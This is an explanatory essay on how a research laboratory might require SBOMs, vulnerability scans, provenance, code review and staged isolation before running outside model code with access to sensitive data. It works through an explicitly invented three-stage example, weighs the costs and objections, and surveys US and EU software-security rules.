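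The restrictions sometimes interfere with the work, usually because the script needs private data. One solution is for a small program that rarely changes to hold the credentials, fetch the data and give the script a read-only copy. Someone reviews that program carefully. The script may change every hour, but it never holds a credential. It can still read the data, so it must not be able to send anything out, and someone has to check its output.

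Reviewing a change makes sense when a version needs more access than the environment allows. The researcher freezes that version by its commit hash, and a reviewer reads it once, in full. This is worthwhile for a long final run on the complete dataset, but not for the dozens of drafts before it. If an agent can rewrite its own script while the job is running, freezing achieves nothing, and the job should stay within the limits even if its first version looked good.

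### The invented model in three stages

In the invented example, the laboratory uses Kubernetes and gives outside code access in three stages.

| Stage | Access | Evidence required | Who decides | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | One GPU, a copy of the test data, no network or credentials | Digest, file hashes, runtime tests | The researcher, using a fixed job template | None, as the template always applies |
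| Scratch | As offline, plus two approved addresses and disposable data | Provenance, matching SBOM, fresh scans without KEV entries, code inspection, a clean offline run | The reviewer | 30 days |
| Ordinary | The same as any researcher's job | A second full reading of the code, fresh scans, a week of clean scratch runs | The reviewer and the owner of the data | 14 days |

The image the laboratory first scanned could not have left the offline stage, because its web server had a flaw listed in the KEV catalogue. Like FedRAMP, the laboratory requires such flaws to be repaired even when other protections are in place. Its policy therefore allows exceptions to the waiting period for new packages, but not to the repair of KEV flaws.

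The laboratory makes an SBOM of the repaired image and runs both scanners again. Neither scanner reports the flaw in the web server, and both detect the outdated packages planted in a test copy. The 38 flaws that the reviewer had already judged remain. Together with the code inspection and the quiet offline run, these results are enough for the scratch stage.

At the scratch stage the job can reach the laboratory's package mirror and a server that collects results, so the reviewer rechecks the 38 flaws and the 20 VEX statements. Three of the flaws are in libraries that handle network traffic. The laboratory installs updates for two of them. An attacker could exploit the third only from a hostile server, and the job can reach only the laboratory's own two servers, so the reviewer accepts it for 30 days. One VEX statement no longer holds, because the evaluation now sends its results through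 code that the supplier had described as never executed. The laboratory updates that package too, and the build system makes a new image, with a new SBOM and two more scans. In the new image, 36 flaws remain.

The administrator repeats the runtime tests and also checks that connections to the two approved servers succeed and all others fail. The evaluation runs for a week on disposable data, with a fake credential in a file. The log shows connections only to the two servers, and nothing opens the file.

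The researcher then asks for ordinary access to compare the model with two unreleased ones on the full private dataset. This is the hardest decision, and most of the evidence so far helps little with it, because code with ordinary access could steal the weights without exploiting a flaw in any package. The decision depends mainly on what the code does, so a second person reads the five model files and the evaluation script from beginning to end.

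The reviewer also insists on upgrading Transformers to 5.17.0, which could wait while the job was isolated. The upgrade breaks one of the five model files, so a researcher changes twelve lines to repair it. Both readers check the change, and the laboratory repeats the scans and two days of scratch runs on the new image. The upgrade removes CVE-2026-5241, leaving 35 flaws on record, each with a reason.

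The reviewer and the person responsible for the unreleased weights approve ordinary access for 14 days. The approval covers one image digest, one commit of the five files and one version of the evaluation script. The start program checks all the hashes before the job receives any credentials.

On the ninth day the researcher adds a new accuracy measure to the evaluation script. The script's hash no longer matches the one in the approval, so the next job gets no credentials. The researcher tests the new version at the scratch stage while a colleague reads the 30 changed lines, and the reviewer then adds the new hash to the approval without changing its end date. Nobody asks for a renewal, so after the fourteenth day the cluster rejects any request to run the model with ordinary access.

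## Should the evidence be required? The argument and the objections

The invented laboratory gives outside code ordinary access only after a reviewer has examined the evidence. The argument for such a precondition has four premises:

1. An unrestricted run exposes assets worth protecting.
2. Known flaws and untracked components give attackers a real route to those assets.
3. The evidence finds or reduces these weaknesses at an acceptable cost.
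4. If the evidence is optional, people will skip it when work is urgent.

Anyone who accepts all four premises has a good reason to require the evidence, though not a conclusive one, because another measure might protect the same assets with fewer resources. Governments have made similar arguments about software that organisations buy. CISA and its partners, for example, call SBOMs a necessary step towards informed security decisions. Research code differs enough from bought software that each premise needs to be tested separately.

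### What a run can reach

On a shared cluster an unrestricted run clearly exposes valuable assets, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

But whether the premise holds depends on the machine. A spare workstation with only public data and a throwaway account holds little worth stealing. The premise therefore gives much stronger support to a rule based on what the code can access when it runs than to a rule for all outside code.

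### Whether known flaws are the route

Attackers use known flaws, including the four-year-old kernel flaw in CISA's June warning, and the Log4j flaw was hard to trace without an inventory. But the attackers who compromised Trivy and LiteLLM needed no catalogued flaw in their victims' software, because the victims installed the malicious releases themselves.

*Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption by Software Organizations* (Williams and Migues, 2025) describes a general shift from exploiting developers' mistakes to planting code in dependencies. It cites Sonatype, a company that sells tools for checking dependencies, which counted 512,847 malicious packages between November 2023 and November 2024, 156% more than the year before. Mondoo's count for 2025 was less than half as large, so the two companies must be counting differently, and neither figure measures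 successful attacks.

Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of how attackers got into research clusters. Flaws in the kernel, the GPU driver and libraries that read untrusted files could plausibly help an attacker. Most of the other flaws in a typical scan report probably would not, since hostile code that is already running has no use for them.

### What the evidence costs

A scan may find nearly all the known flaws in one image and fewer than a quarter in another, so the benefit varies. The machine time is small, but the staff time is larger, and there seem to be no published figures for it in research laboratories.

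Studies of commercial software report opinions on the costs and benefits of such requirements. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, cites researchers who argue that many security frameworks add process requirements without a proportionate reduction in risk. The review also covers a study in which software vendors expected to pass the cost of SBOMs on to their customers.

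*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2025 discussion among 12 people from six US government agencies, whom the meeting's rules keep anonymous. One participant said that SBOMs let agency staff analyse only the components that had changed in each new version, instead of the whole version. Another found the quality of the data and the tools frustrating. CISA and its partners state that organisations with SBOMs respond to new flaws much faster, but give no measurements.

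Research code may take more work to track than commercial software because it changes more often. The same agencies recommend a new SBOM for every version. This takes little work if the build system generates the SBOM, but somebody still has to judge any new findings.

In the invented example, the last review before ordinary access took about 12 hours of people's time. Two readers spent a total of six hours on the code, the reviewer spent four on scan findings, and the runtime tests and logs took two. The builds and scans ran unattended.

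### Whether people skip optional checks

Williams and Migues interviewed 61 people at nine companies that were already working to secure their software supply chains. They scored each company on 73 tasks, from 0 (not started) to 1 (fully adopted). The table gives the average scores for seven of the tasks.

| Task | Average adoption |
|---|---|
| Run automated security scanners | 0.97 |
| Keep dependencies updated | 0.44 |
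| Deliver SBOMs to customers | 0.19 |
| Prevent developers from bypassing the vetting of components | 0.14 |
| Deliver build provenance | 0.08 |
| Use the SBOMs of other suppliers | 0.03 |
| Make reproducible builds | 0.03 |

Scanning was nearly universal even though no customer's approval depended on each scan, probably because many companies had built it into their automated pipelines. The claim that people skip optional evidence therefore looks wrong for checks that run by themselves. It fits SBOMs and provenance better, since both scored low, although urgency was probably not the main reason. The interviews took place in 2022 and 2023, when the tools were less mature, and interviewees may have seen the documents as formalities that nobody enforced.

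There is less evidence on urgency. LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule in the week of the October attack. Participants at the agencies' meeting also observed that unpatched software rarely interrupts daily work, so managers see little reason to stop developers over it.

A written requirement alone does not solve this problem. Hamer and colleagues cite findings from earlier industry meetings that companies provide only the minimum needed to comply, and the 0.14 for preventing bypass suggests that developers at most of the nine companies could get around vetting. A precondition needs software that refuses to run jobs without the required evidence, such as the invented laboratory's admission control.

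### Isolation as a substitute

If a container can reach nothing of value, its contents hardly matter. Depthfirst's advice to move untrusted work into small virtual machines follows similar reasoning. This reasoning also has some support in research that maps the techniques used in the SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils attacks to the measures that counter them. The ten highest-ranked measures listed by Williams and Migues include limiting access by role, protecting network boundaries, monitoring systems and encrypting or otherwise protecting stored data. Two others, updating dependencies and fixing the riskiest vulnerabilities, rely on knowing what is installed and which flaws it has, but the list includes neither SBOMs nor provenance.

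The reply is that isolation can also fail, as the sandbox and hypervisor flaws of 2026 showed, and it is weaker for GPU jobs. A laboratory that relies on isolation also needs evidence that it works, namely patched hosts and tests showing that forbidden actions are blocked.

The more important reply is that some research code needs access to sensitive material. A job that compares a stranger's model with two unreleased ones on private data has to read that data, and a laboratory may also need to put the unreleased weights on the same machine. Isolation can still block the network, but what is inside the container now matters. The objection therefore holds for offline tests on public data, but not for the runs that matter most to an attacker.

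### Paperwork and false confidence

The US government's budget office, OMB, argues that paperwork displaces security work. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), its director criticises the government's earlier requirements as "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. OMB gives no figures for the burden.

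OMB's complaint concerns attestations, in which a supplier's chief executive vouches for how the company develops software. A participant at the agencies' meeting remarked that a clean kitchen can still produce dangerous food. An SBOM or a scan describes the software rather than the process used to develop it, and the laboratory can make both itself, so OMB's criticism applies to them less directly.

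But checking scan findings can still take time away from reading the code. In the invented review, the reviewer spent four of the 12 hours on scan findings that had almost no bearing on whether the publisher's code would steal the weights. A reviewer with only six hours would do better to spend them reading the code and let software block the findings in the KEV catalogue.

A clean file can also make people too confident, which is the danger behind Martinez's comparison of an SBOM to a list of ingredients. Some of the agencies' staff were equally sceptical about reachability tools. They said there are two stories about these tools, one that they are doing well and the other "how much do you want to bet that we are doing well".

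Nobody seems to have measured whether reviewers grant more access after a clean scan than they otherwise would. A laboratory can limit this risk by writing its rule so that a bad scan blocks access but a clean scan is not enough to grant it.

### Delay and unmanaged machines

A researcher who must wait a week for a review may instead run the code on a personal workstation, where it can often read saved passwords and access tokens. A strict rule could therefore leave the laboratory less safe than no rule.

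Williams and Migues found conditions that make this likely. The companies they studied competed on features, and developers felt they had to bring in new components and containers. Some companies put unscanned components into the internal package store and first checked them when a production build used them. The score for restricting developers to trusted sources was 0.25. These were software companies with security teams, and academic groups probably have even less control over where people run code.

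There are no good figures on how long such reviews delay research or how often researchers avoid them. A laboratory can collect its own by recording the time from each request to its decision and by looking for outside model code on machines the rule does not cover. If the amount of outside code on those machines rises after the rule begins, the reviews are probably too slow.

The best remedy is a restricted run that needs no approval. In the invented laboratory, a researcher can use the fixed template to start an offline test within minutes, and waits for approval only when the code needs more access. Most repositories never reach that stage, because the first test shows that the model isn't useful.

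### Hostile code

Scans, SBOMs and hardened images do little against deliberately malicious code. Hardened runtime settings are the exception, since they limit both malicious and careless code.

Reading the code helps but may not settle what its author intended. Hamer and colleagues report a discussion in which participants described how an attacker could copy a textbook example of a known weakness into a project and, if caught, call it a mistake. A reviewer doesn't have to determine intent, because a weakness that lets outsiders run commands must be removed either way. The participants also thought that people are still good at noticing deliberately obscured code, even if they cannot decode it. A laboratory could reasonably refuse any repository with obscured code that the publisher won't explain.

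This objection should change what the laboratory requires. If it required only an SBOM and a scan, it would block an outdated web server but allow a script that copies credentials. It should also require provenance, a review of the custom code and an observed run, and it should block network access for any job that can run without it.

### What governments require

The United States tried a general requirement and withdrew it. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* traces the policy to the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which attackers put a backdoor into updates of widely used network-management software. A presidential order followed in 2021, and in 2022 OMB memorandum M-22-18 required agencies to obtain a signed statement of secure development practices from the producers of certain software before using it. Hamer and colleagues describe a 2025 order that called for machine-readable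 evidence instead, and a later order that dropped this provision.

On 23 January 2026 OMB rescinded M-22-18 and its companion, M-23-16. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) interprets this as a move from a uniform approach to requirements set by each agency. Agencies "may choose" to keep using the attestation form or to require a current SBOM by contract, but they must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. For cloud platforms, OMB advises agencies that request an SBOM to request one for the running environment. That advice suits model code too, because an SBOM of a repository can omit most of what is in the container image.

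Contracts can still make an SBOM compulsory. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) notes that companies seeking work on the US missile-defence programme Golden Dome will need detailed bills of materials. Without a clear duty, suppliers often resist. Staff at the agencies' meeting described vendors who delivered partial SBOMs or argued that the government didn't directly require them to supply a full one. One agency used its size to make vendors comply, which a small laboratory can't do. Another participant's agency asked for the source code and made its own SBOM. A laboratory that works with public repositories can do this more easily.

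The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), by contrast, requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to draw up a machine-readable SBOM and bars them from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Breaking these rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning due within 24 hours (cyberresilienceact.eu, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026).

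The SBOM has to cover "at the very least" the top-level dependencies, so one that lists only the dozen packages in the invented repository's dependency file could meet the minimum. Manufacturers have to give the SBOM to the authorities on a reasoned request, but can decide whether customers see it.

### Whether the law reaches code inside a laboratory

For code that a laboratory runs only internally, the answer is mostly no.

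| Source | Status in December 2026 | Effect on code run only inside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| US memoranda M-22-18 and M-23-16 | Withdrawn | None |
| OMB's memorandum of January 2026 | In force for federal agencies | An agency's own laboratory probably has to list the software, but needs no SBOM |
| 2026 Minimum Elements for an SBOM | Voluntary | None, unless a contract or internal rule adopts them |
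| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Main duties from 11 December 2027 | None for software that the laboratory makes for its own use |

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to products supplied commercially. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), written by Commission staff and not its official position, confirm that the Act does not cover products made only for the maker's own use. The Act also exempts open-source software that its makers do not monetise, so a university group that publishes a model for free will normally not have to provide an SBOM. A company that releases free model code to bring customers to its paid platform may be covered, because the Act treats the intention to earn money this way as commercial. A laboratory that later sells its internal tools would also have to comply.

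Other laws may apply to some laboratories. The EU has separate cybersecurity rules for operators of essential services, and member states may add requirements for the products those operators use. The Act also allows any organisation to set stricter conditions for what it buys or uses. Laboratories therefore usually decide for themselves whether to require evidence for research model code.

### Four rules compared

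A laboratory could require evidence for every run of outside code or only for access to sensitive assets. It could instead isolate all outside code without asking for evidence, or leave the choice to each researcher.

Suppose the invented laboratory tries 60 outside repositories a month, and six of them turn out to need private data or unreleased weights. At 12 hours per review, the four rules compare as follows.

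| Rule | Review time per month | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for every run | 720 hours | Someone examines all outside code | Long waits, rushed reviews and a motive to use other machines |
| Evidence only for access to sensitive assets | 72 hours | Reviewers concentrate on the runs that could do most damage | Depends on the isolation of the other 54 |
| Isolation without evidence | None | Limits unknown flaws and hostile code too | The six runs cannot get what they need |
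| Researcher's discretion | Varies | No waiting | One person accepts a risk to other people's data |

The 720 hours would occupy four or five people full time. Reviewers could reuse some work across similar images, but Liu and colleagues found that most packages appeared in only one project, so this may not save much time.

A simple calculation shows when a review is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance that an unreviewed run causes a serious loss, *r* the share of such losses that the review prevents, *L* the size of the loss and *c* the cost of the review. The review pays for itself if

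*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the laboratory would need 2,000 hours of work to replace credentials and rebuild machines after an ordinary job was compromised. A 12-hour review would then save more time than it takes only if *p* × *r* exceeds 12 ÷ 2,000, or 0.6%. If the review prevents half of such losses, more than about one run in 83 would have to go badly wrong. If the theft of unreleased weights made the loss a hundred times larger, the threshold would fall to about one run in 8,300. For an offline run on disposable data, where the worst likely outcome is 20 hours spent rebuilding one machine, the same review would take more time than it saved even if every run went wrong, because it would save an average of only 10 hours per run.

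These numbers are invented, and nobody knows *p* for research repositories. But the loss differs so much between the two kinds of run that the comparison gives the same result over a wide range of guesses. It favours requiring evidence only for runs that access sensitive assets and isolating all others by default. The laboratory has to count broad credentials, and shared folders that other jobs can run code from, as sensitive assets, or it will wrongly treat runs that can reach them as isolated.

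Requiring evidence for every run makes sense where all the data is sensitive, as in a hospital's research environment, or where the isolation is too weak to trust. Making evidence discretionary is reasonable on machines with nothing to steal and no route to other machines. Isolation without evidence suits a group that only tests public models on public data, or a laboratory with nobody qualified to judge the evidence.

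The rules also need not treat all evidence alike. The laboratory can automatically make an SBOM and scan the image for all 60 repositories, which takes a few minutes of machine time each. It can let the offline runs go ahead whatever the result. If a package turns out to be malicious, the laboratory can search the stored SBOMs to see which jobs used it. The six runs that need more access wait for a reviewer.
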